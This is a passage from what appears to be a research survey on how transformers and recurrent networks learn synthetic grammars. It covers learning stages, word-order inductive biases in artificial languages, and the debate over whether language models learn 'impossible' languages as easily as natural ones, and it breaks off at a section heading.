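Studying a finished model reveals little about the order in which it learned the grammar. In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) followed that order by splitting grammars into subgrammars. A subgrammar is, roughly, a hidden symbol together with all the rules that can apply beneath it, such as the rules for noun phrases in English. They proved that the model's avoidable loss on the whole grammar is the sum of its avoidable losses on the parts, each averaged over the contexts in which the part occurs. This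 follows because the log-probability of a string is a sum over its tokens, and the terms of that sum can be grouped by subgrammar.

Recursion multiplies the model's errors. One of their grammars rewrites S as `x` with probability p and as `(S and S)` otherwise, so a derivation contains 1/(2p − 1) copies of S on average, which is 1.25 for p = 0.9 and 5 for p = 0.6. If the model makes the same average error at every S, its total error is proportional to the average number of copies.

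Schulz and colleagues trained small transformers on hand-designed grammars, and the loss on all the subgrammars fell together. The theorem does not require this, since a model could learn one subgrammar before starting the next. Their proof that learning is parallel assumes that a training step that improves the model on one subgrammar never makes it worse on another. They suspect that their models meet this condition because the models are large compared with the tiny grammars.

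They also trained some models on one subgrammar before the full grammar. Two-layer models trained this way could reach a lower final loss on the full grammar than models trained on it the whole time, but four-layer models showed no such benefit. At both sizes, the early training made the attention layers of independently trained models more similar, and they remained more similar after training on the full grammar.

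Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, had instead found that the loss fell in separate steps as the amount of data grew, and that at each step the model began to use tokens from further back. Their grammars are quite different, with random rules, no recursion and the same tree shape for every string. The model predicts only the last token, which shares a parent with its neighbours but only a more remote ancestor with earlier tokens. Its correlation with the earlier tokens is therefore weaker, and a learner needs more data to tell a weaker correlation from chance.

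The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because Schulz and colleagues tracked progress on each part of the grammar, while Cagnetta and Wyart tracked how much context the model used. A model could improve on every subgrammar at once while still relying on nearby tokens in all of them.

The number of rules each symbol uses also affects how transformers learn a grammar. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) used strings of four tokens. A root produces two hidden symbols, each of which produces two tokens, and the model predicts the fourth token from the first three. One setting controls how evenly a symbol's probability is spread over its possible rules, so that each symbol uses many rules in a dense grammar and a handful in a sparse one.

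With 48 symbols and a dense grammar, the loss fell to the lowest value possible for a model that uses only the third token, the fourth token's sibling. It stayed there until training had run for roughly a thousand times as many steps, then fell to the lowest value possible with the full context. With a sparse grammar, the loss fell directly to the full-context value. The first two tokens carried relatively more information in sparse grammars, so the difference was not due to their being less useful there.

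On a dense grammar with V symbols, the number of steps was proportional to V for the first stage of learning and to V³ for the second. On a sparse grammar, the number of steps needed to learn everything was proportional to √V.

Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta derived the exponents 1 and 1/2 for a much simpler learner, a table with one adjustable number for each pair of neighbouring symbols. They assumed training with Adam, a common optimiser that changes each number at a rate that depends on the signal in its gradient divided by the noise. In a sparse grammar, only about one sample in V contains the first symbol of a given pair. This divides the signal by V but the noise only by √V, so learning takes √V times as long. Plain gradient descent doesn't divide by the noise, and the same calculation then gives learning times that grow as V for sparse grammars and V² for dense ones, so the learning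 times depend partly on the optimiser. The exponent 3 for the second stage has been measured but not derived.

These results suggest that Schulz and colleagues may have seen no stages because their hand-designed grammars appear to have few rules per symbol, which would put them on the sparse side. This is a guess, because their experiments also differed in having models predict every token and in using grammars that allowed recursion.

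### Learning to parse from local statistics

If every string has the same tree, a model never has to find where the phrases are. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) removes this simplification by letting each hidden symbol become either two or three symbols. A grammar with L levels of rules then produces strings of 2^L to 3^L tokens, and the number of possible trees grows exponentially with string length. Each training string is labelled with its root symbol, one of several, and the model has to learn to label new strings.

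They proposed an algorithm that learns the rules from such examples. If two different pairs of adjacent tokens can come from the same hidden symbol, both pairs have the same statistical relation to the root label, because any information about the root has to pass through that symbol. The algorithm measures how each pair and triple of adjacent tokens correlates with the label and groups those with matching correlations. It treats each group as a hidden symbol, then repeats the procedure on these symbols to find those at each higher level.

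The algorithm needs enough data for the correlations to stand out from sampling noise. The required number of examples grows as a power of the number of rules and of the vocabulary size. As grammars get deeper, it grows only polynomially with typical string length, even though the number of trees grows exponentially. Parley and colleagues report that deep convolutional networks and transformers needed the amounts of data that their theory predicts. This supports their conjecture that the networks also group tokens by correlation, but a different method with the same data requirement would fit the evidence equally well.

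The theory depends on the rules being random, which almost always leaves some correlation to exploit. For grammars with a fixed tree, earlier work by Cagnetta and others found that learning becomes practically impossible when the rules are chosen to make the useful correlations cancel. Such a grammar is no harder to parse for an algorithm that already knows the rules.

Ordinary language modelling provides no root labels. *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) used the same family of grammars but trained transformers to predict the last token of each string. Three levels of rules allow 1,872 tree shapes, but Parley tested the models only on strings in which every symbol had branched into three, a shape that occurs about once in 8,000 training strings.

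The loss again fell in stages, with plateaus at values that Parley could calculate from the grammar. Early in training, the models used only their first few layers and the last few tokens. Later, the middle layers held the most abstract hidden symbols, and the layers after them refined the prediction.

Parley compares this arrangement to the inside-outside algorithm, which gives the Bayes-optimal prediction for a PCFG. The inside pass works up from the tokens and computes how probable each stretch is under each hidden symbol. Some symbols fit a stretch by chance, so the outside pass works down from the root and uses the rest of the string to discount them. Stages therefore also occur when the tree varies, at least for models trained only on the last token.

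### How often a rule occurs

If weak correlations slow learning, more examples of a rule should help. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues measured how much they help, using training data generated by finite-state machines, which are simpler than grammars. Such a machine emits a symbol with each transition between states. Their sampler fixes how often a training set uses a chosen group of transitions.

For every state, the sampler computes the probability that the rest of the string will use those transitions 0 times, once, twice and so on. Two stretches of a string use the transitions twice in total if their counts are 0 and 2, 1 and 1, or 2 and 0, so the sampler adds the probabilities of these cases. To draw a training set with N uses, the sampler first divides N among the strings with the correct probabilities. It then builds each string step by step, weighting every choice by the chance of reaching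 the string's quota from there. Drawing ordinary training sets and keeping only those with N uses would also work, but it would take far too long for most values of N.

In one experiment, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues generated 952 random machines with 50 states and 10 symbols. They trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and measured the error on the chosen symbol alone. When the sampler set how many times the symbol occurred, the error fell as the count increased. Under ordinary sampling, the error rose with the count up to about 250 occurrences, then fell.

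In the second curve, the rarest symbols seem easier to learn than slightly more common ones because few machines produce any symbol so rarely, and those that do are easier to learn anyway. The curve therefore doesn't show that a little more data makes a symbol harder to learn. The same problem can affect natural text, where a rare construction may be common only in certain kinds of document.

The sampler also showed a known weakness of transformers more clearly. As PARITY strings became more common in training, the transformer's error on them levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained each architecture at one fixed size without tuning it, so the curves do not show the best that either can do. Other properties of the strings can also still vary when the count is fixed. Training sets with more uses of a loop may contain longer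 strings, and the length could account for part of the effect.

### Longer, deeper and damaged strings

All the measurements of learning so far used valid strings from the training grammar. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that transformers are more likely to generalize reliably to longer strings than they were trained on if C-RASP can define the language. By this criterion, they should generalize well to longer strings in 1-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck, but not in k-Dyck with several types of bracket.

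Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained only on correct strings were poor at continuing a string with some digits altered at random. Adding errors to 10% of the training data made models considerably more robust. These models also learned to switch between two modes of generation, one with grammatical mistakes and one without.

Schulz and colleagues used a small transformer trained on a simple grammar of nested parentheses to separate the effects of context length and nesting depth. They extended the context either by adding material without deeper nesting or by applying the recursive rule repeatedly. The correct next-token probabilities were identical in every case. The model's error stayed low when the context grew without deeper nesting, but rose as the nesting got deeper. Putting other material before the deeply nested part made little difference, even when that material was ungrammatical.

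They saw a similar pattern in GPT-5.1 Instant, which solved all five long but shallow arithmetic expressions and two of the five nested seven deep. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, solved them all. This evidence is only anecdotal, because the test used so few expressions and the model's training data is unknown.

The failure on deep parentheses is hard to reconcile with the prediction from C-RASP, because a model that counted depth correctly would handle them. The model may fail because very deep strings are so rare in the training data that an approximate count barely increases the loss. Schulz and colleagues conjecture that a two-layer transformer with two attention heads could model the grammar correctly to a very great depth, but that gradient descent fails to find the right parameters. They have not constructed such a model, so the failure could instead reflect a limit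 on what a transformer of that size can express.

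## Artificial languages that differ in word order

Researchers have built families of artificial languages that share one structure and differ only in word order. They train networks on each language to find out which orders are easiest to learn, and whether these are also the most common orders in human languages. If they are, ease of learning may help explain why some orders are more common than others.

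More than 80% of human languages put the subject first, followed either by object and verb (SOV, as in Japanese) or by verb and object (SVO, as in English). Orders that start with the object, such as the OVS order of Hixkaryana in Brazil, are very rare. Word order also tends to correlate with other grammatical features. For example, SOV languages usually have postpositions, which follow their noun, while SVO languages usually have prepositions.

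### Equal data and an equal floor

Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to acquire some patterns more easily than others, given equal data. To measure it, researchers train the same architecture on equal amounts of data from two languages that have the same lowest achievable loss. If the model reaches a lower loss on one language, the architecture and its training recipe together are biased towards it.

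Reordering the words leaves the floor where it was. If the generator produces a sentence with probability 1/1,024, the Bayes-optimal predictor's loss over that sentence adds up to 10 bits in any word order, although the bits may fall on different words. (This is exact only if reordering never makes two different sentences identical.)

Comparing natural languages can't isolate the effect of word order on a language model's loss. White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, point out that English and Japanese differ in word order, but also in how they mark subjects and how far verbs agree with them. Their corpora also differ in content and style, and any of these differences could cause a difference in loss. Statistical controls help only a little, because languages vary in many features and there are too few languages to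 separate the effects.

### Reordered English

One way around the problem is to reorder the words of a single corpus. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, rearranged the subjects, objects and verbs of a parsed English corpus into each of the six possible orders. In the SOV version, "The man eats the apples" becomes "The man the apples eats". They then removed a verb and trained an LSTM to predict, from the text on both sides of the gap, whether the verb's subject and object were singular or plural.

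The LSTM was right about the subject 95.7% of the time in the OVS version, 95.4% in SVO, and only 90.6% in SOV. About 1% of languages use OVS order. Ravfogel and colleagues saw no clear relationship between accuracy and how common an order is, though they did not compute a correlation. Accuracy depended more on how often a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb, as the object often does in SOV.

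They suspected that the network favours recent words, so they trained it on SOV sentences without objects. In these sentences, the subject is both the first noun phrase in the clause and the one just before the verb, so the network could learn either rule. When they tested it on sentences whose object differed in number from the subject, its accuracy was 60%, compared with 91% after training on all sentences. A network that consistently followed the second rule would get almost all of these wrong, so the result indicates a bias towards the nearer noun rather than a fixed rule.

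The effect of word order also depended on the rest of the grammar. When Ravfogel and colleagues added suffixes that mark subjects and objects, subject accuracy rose to 99.5% for OVS and 98.9% for VOS, which had been the best and worst orders without the suffixes. White and Cotterell also object that the words inside each phrase kept their English order. The order inside phrases tends to correlate with the order of the main clause, so keeping the English order may have favoured SVO.

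### A grammar with switches

White and Cotterell avoided English altogether. They wrote a PCFG with invented words and six switches, each of which reverses the order of the parts in certain rules. With the switch for verb phrases off, for example, an object comes before its verb, and with it on, the object follows. The other switches control the position of:

- the subject relative to the verb phrase
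- words like "that" relative to the clause they introduce
- prepositions relative to their noun phrase
- adjectives relative to their noun
- relative clauses relative to their noun

When all the switches are off, the language is head-final, meaning that the main word of each phrase comes last. Six switches give 2⁶ = 64 languages. This is one sentence under two settings, with English words substituted in the last column:

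| Switches | Generated sentence | With English words |
|---|---|---|
| 000000, similar to Japanese | `me ob povify rel fusbenders sub serds sub povicateda sa strovokicizeda` | me *ob* help who teachers *sub* students *sub* left that said |
| 011101, similar to English | `fusbenders rel povify me ob sub strovokicizeda sa serds sub povicateda` | teachers who help me *ob sub* said that students *sub* left |

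The particles `sub` and `ob` mark subjects and objects. White and Cotterell sampled 100,000 sentences once and reordered them for every language, so all 64 training sets had the same content. They divided the sentences into ten sets, trained a transformer and an LSTM on 8,000 sentences from each, and averaged the test perplexities.

The LSTMs did about equally well on all 64 languages. The transformers' perplexity varied much more, and they did better with each of the six switches in its head-final setting. Human languages, by contrast, show no strong overall bias towards head-final order, but they tend to put heads on the same side throughout. The transformers did better with matching directions for some pairs of switches and worse for others, such as verb phrases and relative clauses.

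White and Cotterell compared averages for the four main word orders the grammar can produce, but did not calculate a correlation with word order frequency. The transformers did about as well on rare OVS as on common SOV. The grammar cannot produce VSO or OSV because it keeps the verb and object together.

### Memory limits and parsing strategy

Kuribayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Word Order Universals from Cognitively-Motivated Language Models*, measured the match. They adapted the same 64-language design and trained 23 types of model, some of which had limitations like those of human readers. They took the frequency of each word order from 1,616 languages in the World Atlas of Language Structures, a database of grammatical features. About a third of the entries they needed were missing, so they split the count for each language with a gap among all the word orders it could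 have.

The global correlation compares frequency with perplexity across all 64 word orders. The local correlation is calculated separately within the SOV, SVO, OVS and VOS languages and then averaged, so it doesn't compare languages that order subject, object and verb differently. Positive values mean more common orders tend to have lower perplexity.

| Model | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.12 | 0.17 |
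| LSTM | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Transformer with left-corner parsing | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Three-token model with left-corner parsing | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The first three rows suggest that memory limits help, at least locally. A transformer can access any earlier word, while a simple recurrent network has only a running summary of those words.

The models in the last two rows include a parser, so they predict the steps for building a sentence's tree along with its words. A top-down parser commits to a phrase before reaching any of its words, whereas a left-corner parser does so only after completing the phrase's first part. Left-corner parsing is thought to be closer to what people do, because it needs more memory for phrases embedded in the middle of others, which people also find hard. In a regression across all the models, both parsing in general and the left-corner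 strategy were associated with higher correlations, though the evidence for parsing in general was weak on the global measure.

However, memory limits had no clear benefit in models that predicted parsing steps as a sequence, and a more elaborate model with left-corner parsing had a global correlation of −0.18. The models with a parser were also trained on correct trees, unlike the others. Kuribayashi and colleagues add that their version of the left-corner strategy may itself favour head-final orders.

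A correlation of 0.12 across 64 orders is small enough to arise by chance. The global correlations were also mostly lower than the local ones, so the models failed mainly on the order of subject, object and verb. OVS was too easy and SVO too hard even for the model with the best local correlation. Kuribayashi and colleagues suggest that people tend to think of the agent of an event first, a tendency that next-word prediction would not capture.

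### Longer sentences and shorter ones first

*GCG-Based Artificial Languages for Evaluating Inductive Biases of Neural Language Models* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2025) uses languages generated by a categorial grammar, which gives each word a category that states what it combines with and on which side. For example, "chased" takes a noun phrase on its right and then another on its left. This framework can place the subject between the verb and the object, which adds VSO and OSV, and it allows relative clauses such as "the man whom I met". All six main orders, combined with four other binary choices, give 6 × 2⁴ = 96 languages. The paper reports some significant differences from White and Cotterell's results.

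The same researchers then asked which orders help a model with sentences longer than any in training. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, trained models on sentences of 3 to 8 words and tested them on up to 20. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026), they repeated the experiment with the shortest sentences first, as a rough imitation of how children learn. Both studies used 80,000 training sentences per language. The table gives the correlations with typological frequency, with the sign turned so that positive again means commoner orders are easier:

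| Model | 9–10 words, random order | 9–10 words, shortest first | 11–20 words, random order | 11–20 words, shortest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.17 | −0.21 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

On new sentences of the training length, the correlations after training in random order were 0.14 for the LSTM and −0.13 for the simple recurrent network. The match with human languages is therefore clearer when models have to generalize. It is still weak, because even a correlation of 0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. On the longest sentences, the LSTM's average perplexity was lowest for SOV (132), but OSV, which is rare among human languages, came second (142), ahead of SVO (161).

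Presenting short sentences first weakened the match in every row of the table, though only slightly for the transformer. It also changed which languages were easy. Across the 96 languages, the LSTM's perplexities on short sentences with and without this curriculum had a correlation of only 0.04. This low correlation overstates the change, because the LSTM's averages for the six main orders all lay between 38.4 and 39.1 without the curriculum, and small disturbances can change the ranking of such close values. El-Naggar and colleagues consider two interpretations. If children do learn from short sentences first, earlier studies may have overestimated the match. Alternatively, sorting by length may be too crude an imitation of how children learn.

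### Crossing dependencies and stacks

The newest study in this line, *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026), presents 32 artificial languages that are mildly context-sensitive, meaning that they allow a limited amount of crossing between dependencies. Dependencies cross in the Swiss German equivalent of "We Hans the house helped paint", for example, because "Hans" belongs with "helped" and "the house" with "paint". The artificial languages use only SOV and VOS, the main word orders for which linguists have documented this construction.

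Researchers compared plain networks with versions that had an added stack. The simpler kind of stack blends the results of all possible actions into one memory, while the more powerful kind keeps the alternatives separate. A simple recurrent network with the blended stack had the lowest average perplexity over seven test sets, at 286 compared with 316 for the plain transformer.

With the sign reversed as before, this network's rank correlations with typological frequency were 0.58 on sentences of 9 or 10 words and between 0.39 and 0.62 on four test sets of complex crossing constructions. The plain transformer's correlation was also 0.58 on the 9- and 10-word sentences, but between −0.35 and −0.58 on the complex constructions. For transformers, whether common word orders appear easier depends on the test. SOV is so much more common than VOS that this one contrast may account for much of each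 correlation.

El-Naggar and colleagues connect the result to the "less is more" hypothesis that limited memory helps children learn language. As an alternative explanation, they note that results from models with the more powerful stack varied more between random seeds, which could hide a match with human languages.

### The same architecture on natural languages

Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins (2026), in *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages*, tested whether biases measured on artificial languages predict anything about natural ones. They trained small transformers on 192 artificial languages, which combine the six possible orders of subject, verb and object with the 32 settings of five switches. They then compared these models with existing ones of similar design, each trained on one natural language.

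On the artificial languages, the transformers again did better with head-final settings. The position of relative clauses had the largest effect. Perplexity was 4 to 7 points lower when they came before their noun, although human languages put them after the noun about four times as often. Arzt and colleagues tested several known regularities of human word order instead of computing a single correlation. The models either failed to show these regularities or showed the reverse.

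The ranking of the main orders also changed with the amount of data. With 5 MB of text, SOV was easiest and VSO hardest. With 10 MB, the three orders with the verb before the subject were easiest and SVO was hardest.

Among the 68 natural languages, SVO and SOV languages were equally easy to model with 5 MB of data. With 1 GB, the median loss was 1.32 bits per character of the equivalent English text for SVO and 1.45 for SOV. The gap still grew with data after Arzt and colleagues controlled for the complexity of word forms, the resources available for each language and the share of web text. They conclude that data, rather than architecture, produce the word-order preferences seen in practice, and they suspect that the quality of the text matters.

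Their evidence is strong against using the artificial rankings to predict which natural languages a transformer will model well, but weaker as proof that word order has no effect of its own in natural text. The natural corpora reintroduce the confounds that artificial languages were meant to remove, and the SVO advantage became clear only at 100 MB, ten times the size of the largest artificial training sets. Words in the artificial languages also have no meaning, so a model can't use a verb to predict which nouns are likely to be its object.

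### From easier to commoner

Kuribayashi and colleagues state that the inference assumes that languages evolve towards word orders that people can learn and process easily, and that a model's perplexity measures that ease. The second assumption is doubtful if the ranking of word orders changes with the architecture, the grammar, the amount of data and the order of training. If researchers choose the model that best matches human languages, the match may be luck, because they are choosing among 23 types of model. A model's correlation with human languages would be more informative if independent evidence showed that the model learns as people do.

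Memory limits are the best-supported explanation on the learner's side, because simple recurrent networks often matched human languages better than transformers in studies with different grammars. But the curriculum halved their correlation on the longest sentences, and memory limits did not help every model with a parser. The evidence for parsing strategy comes mainly from Kuribayashi and colleagues, whose models were also given correct trees.

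Word order may also reflect the needs of communication. Listeners have to work out who did what to whom, and a verb between the subject and object helps them tell the two apart. Ravfogel and colleagues note that SOV languages, which lack this cue, more often mark case. The languages with switches and their categorial successors can't test this idea properly, because particles already mark every subject and object. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that ease of parsing did not help to predict the frequency of word orders once they had accounted for perplexity, but their sentences contained little ambiguity for word order to resolve.

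Historical accident could skew the distribution of word orders even if no order were easier than another. Related languages often inherit their word order, so an order that one ancestor passed on to hundreds of descendants is counted hundreds of times. Kuribayashi and colleagues mention counting language families instead, but they follow common practice in the field and count languages. Recomputing the correlations with one count per family would show how much of the match comes from a few large families.

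## Impossible languages

An impossible language is an artificial language with rules that linguists believe no human language could have. Some of the word orders in the previous section are rare, but linguists don't rule them out. Several linguists have argued that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones, and that studying these models therefore can't teach us anything about human language. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether models do learn them as easily by training transformers on shuffled, reversed and otherwise altered text.

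### The argument

English questions are the standard example of a rule that depends on phrases rather than word position. "The dog will bark" becomes "Will the dog bark?", so a learner might conclude that the third word moves to the front. But in "The dog in the corner will bark", moving the third word gives "In the dog the corner will bark?" English speakers move the auxiliary verb of the main clause, however many words come before it. To find it, they need to know the sentence's constituents, the phrases nested inside it.

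In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, Hunter (2024) writes that rules based on constituents are everywhere in human languages, while nobody has found a pattern that is based on counting and cannot be described in terms of constituents. Linguists usually explain this by saying that children cannot acquire count-based rules in normal development.

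The argument against language models has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A theory of human language should describe the languages that children can acquire and exclude those that they can't.
2. Language models learn possible and impossible languages equally well.
3. Language models therefore say nothing about human language.

In a 2023 newspaper essay, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull called ChatGPT and similar programs "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". They linked to one experiment, by Mitchell and Bowers (2020), who trained recurrent networks on text with unnatural features such as partly reversed sentences. The networks still matched verbs to singular and plural subjects with high accuracy. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) point out that this was the only experiment the claim's defenders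 had cited. Because it covered one grammatical skill in an older kind of network, Kallini and colleagues ran a broader test on transformers.

### Shuffling, reversal and counting

Kallini and colleagues started from BabyLM, an English corpus that roughly imitates the language a child encounters, and applied a rule to every sentence. The table shows what each rule does to "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." The tokenizer splits "bookshelf" into `books`, `he` and `lf`.

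| Family | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | New random order for every sentence | `messy books his he very . lf He cleans` |
| Shuffle | One fixed order for each sentence length | `He messy . lf his very books cleans he` |
| Shuffle | One fixed order within each group of three tokens | `his He cleans books very messy . he lf` |
| Shuffle | Every second token first, then the rest | `He his messy he . cleans very books lf` |
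| Reversal | Reverse everything after a marker, R | `He cleans his very messy books R . lf he` |
| Reversal | Reverse the whole sentence | `. lf he R books messy very his cleans He` |
| Counting | Number marker four tokens after the verb | `He clean his very messy books S he lf .` |
| Counting | Number marker four words after the verb | `He clean his very messy books he lf S .` |

In the counting languages, S marks a singular verb and P a plural one. Each family has a control language. For the shuffles it is unaltered English, for the reversals it is English with an R at a random position, and for the counting languages it is English with the number marker directly after the verb.

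These languages are altered English, not the output of a generator, so their loss floors are unknown. Comparing them with English is still informative for every rule except the random shuffle, because the other rules are reversible. An ideal predictor would have the same total loss on a reversibly altered sentence as on the original, as with the reordered sentences in the previous section. If a model does worse on a language made with one of these rules than on English, the cause is how the model learns.

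Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on each language with five random seeds, and measured perplexity on 10,000 test sentences at intervals during training. In every family, the control had the lowest perplexity. The random shuffle had the highest, followed by the shuffles with one order per sentence length, then the local shuffles. Among the local shuffles, smaller groups gave lower perplexity. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the counting languages differed only slightly from theirs.

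The number marker is so rare that it has little effect on average loss, so Kallini and colleagues also measured the loss on the marker alone, which psycholinguists call its surprisal. Surprisal was lowest in the control language, where the marker directly followed the verb, higher when the rule counted tokens, and highest when it counted words. They also compared the marker's surprisal with that of the token that would come next if the marker were missing, and the difference was largest for the control. All the models had learned to predict the marker in the right place, but those trained on counting rules gave it a lower probability.

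Finally, they looked for where each model stores whether the subject is singular or plural. They gave the model the beginning of a sentence twice, once with a singular subject and once with a plural one. They then copied one layer's output at one position from the plural version into the singular version, and checked whether the model now preferred the plural marker. In the control and both counting languages, copying changed the prediction at the subject's position in roughly the first three layers, and at the last position before the marker in later layers. The models therefore solved the natural and unnatural rules in the same way, though the control model learned to do so sooner.

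These results contradict the claim that models learn all languages equally well. They also show that GPT-2 can learn counting rules, as Chomsky and his co-authors would expect.

### The missing control for constituents

Hunter objects that the counting experiment changes two things at once. In the control, the marker is next to the verb. In the counting language, it is four words away, and a count determines where it goes. Linguists claim that human languages allow dependencies between separated words when constituents determine the distance, but not when a count does. Testing for this asymmetry requires separating the marker from the verb in both languages.

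Hunter proposes keeping the language that counts words and comparing it with one in which the marker comes at the end of the verb's object:

| Four words after the verb | After the object |
|---|---|
| She paint the old fence very S slowly | She paint the old fence S very slowly |
| She paint it with a small S brush | She paint it S with a small brush |

Alternatively, the control could stay as it is, and a new counting language could start its count where an auxiliary such as "will" would stand. This gives "He always clean his messy S bookshelf" instead of "He always clean S his messy bookshelf". Hunter acknowledges difficulties with both designs. In the first, linguists disagree about what counts as the object in phrases like "look up the number". In the second, the marker always follows a verb in one language but can follow any kind of word in the other, which could make the first language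 easier for a reason unrelated to constituents.

Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, welcome these pairs as candidates for future experiments. Without such a control, the counting results could mean only that a marker is easier to predict right after the verb than four words later.

### Twelve languages, then nine

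All of this evidence came from English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) built corpora of the same sentences in 12 languages, with about 10 million words in the English version. They trained GPT-2 small on each language and on nine shuffled or reversed variants of it. In 11 of the 12 languages, the natural version had a lower average perplexity than all its variants at every checkpoint. In Italian, swapping each pair of neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the gaps shrank during training, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese.

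Yang and colleagues then found that perplexity only partly separates all the natural languages from all the impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three tokens. A classifier that used only the perplexities had a macro F1 score of 0.75, where 1 means perfect separation. Labelling everything impossible would score about 0.47, because there were nine impossible variants for every natural language.

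Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, reached a more negative conclusion. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six alterations of each, giving 54 pairs. The natural version was easier on average in 28 pairs, close to the 27 expected by chance (p = 0.89). In most cases the two learning curves nearly coincided. Perplexity also varied more between natural languages than between versions of the same language.

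The studies share a method but differ in many details:

| | Kallini and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | BabyLM | Parallel translations | Wikipedia |
| Alterations | Shuffles, reversals, counting | Shuffles, full reversal | Two shuffles, two reversals, counting, swapping the first and third tokens |
| Tokens | Pieces of words | Mostly pieces of words | Whole words |
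| Runs per language | 5 | 3 | Apparently 1 |

The last entry is an inference. Ziv and colleagues report about 81 hours of computing, at about an hour per run. Their nine languages, each with six altered versions and three controls, make 81 training sets, which suggests one run per set. If so, another random seed might have reversed the result for pairs whose curves almost coincide.

### Sources of the disagreement

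The mix of alterations explains much of the difference. In Ziv and colleagues' results, the natural version won in eight of nine languages against swapping neighbouring tokens, but in only two of nine against reversing whole sentences and two of nine against swapping the first and third tokens. It won 16 of the 27 comparisons with the other three alterations. A set with more shuffles and fewer reversals would probably have given a total higher than 28, and most of Yang and colleagues' variants were shuffles.

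Researchers have no agreed way to choose the mix. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls Kallini and colleagues' ordering of impossible languages arbitrary because it is not based on how many linguistic rules each language breaks. Ziv and colleagues count the result of swapping two tokens at the start of a sentence as impossible because the swap breaks up constituents, but it leaves most of the sentence intact. A model could treat such a language almost like the original and still be sensitive to more thorough violations.

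Counting how often a model does better on the natural language gives a tiny gap the same weight as a large one, and a result no better than chance does not prove that the languages are equally easy. The pooled comparisons also set natural languages against altered versions of other languages. Natural languages differ in perplexity for reasons such as word structure and tokenization, so a model could have lower perplexity on every natural language than on its altered versions and still have higher perplexity on Arabic than on shuffled English. Comparisons within each language are a better test of the narrower question of whether a language is easier for a model than its impossible counterpart.

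Tokenization may explain the conflicting results on full reversal. Kallini and colleagues' reversal turns `books he lf` into `lf he books`, so the model has to predict the end of a word before its beginning. Ziv and colleagues kept words intact by using whole words as tokens. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the difference. Ziv and colleagues concede that their training settings could have influenced the results, but argue that a sound measure of human-like learning should not be so sensitive to such settings, an argument that also weakens any conclusion from the positive results.

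Another experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how much the results depend on what the test measures. They rearranged the determiners, numbers, adjectives and nouns inside noun phrases in English, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Some of the new orders occur in no known language, as in "She enjoyed fantastically interesting three books the a lot". Perplexity was lower than on the natural text for every order they tried, although the difference was significant only in English. They suggest the rearranged text is more predictable because it has no exceptions, whereas ordinary English allows phrases like "a beautiful five days". The rearrangement may therefore have reduced the lowest perplexity a model could reach.

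They therefore also tested how often a model preferred a sentence in the order it was trained on to the same sentence in the other order. In all four languages, models trained on natural text did this more reliably than models trained on either unattested order. Perplexity had not shown this difference.

### Structure lost and structure hidden

Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the languages that were hardest for GPT-2 are poor tests of Chomsky's claim. The random shuffle has no word order to learn. A sentence of nine different tokens has 362,880 possible orders, so even a predictor that knew which nine tokens were coming would have a loss of 18.5 bits on their order, or about 2 bits per token. In English, most orders of a given set of words are usually very unlikely, so the loss is far smaller. Any learner,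 whatever its biases, would therefore do worse on the random shuffle than on English.

The shuffles with one order per sentence length do contain structure, but Bowers and Mitchell describe them as a separate random language for every length. Many such languages would unsurprisingly be harder to learn than one. Yang and colleagues add that a model predicting from left to right has no direct access to the sentence's length, which determines the order. The gap on these languages is real, since the alteration is reversible, but it may reflect the complexity of the rule rather than any resemblance to human learning.

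Bowers and Mitchell also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which state that a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They conclude that failures on impossible languages are expected and prove nothing, whereas each success counts against the models. Kallini and colleagues' models did learn partly reversed English almost as well as the control, much as the recurrent networks had in 2020. However, the theorems guarantee only that some languages will be hard, not which ones, so a learner that failed on exactly the languages children can't acquire would still be of great interest.

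### Information locality

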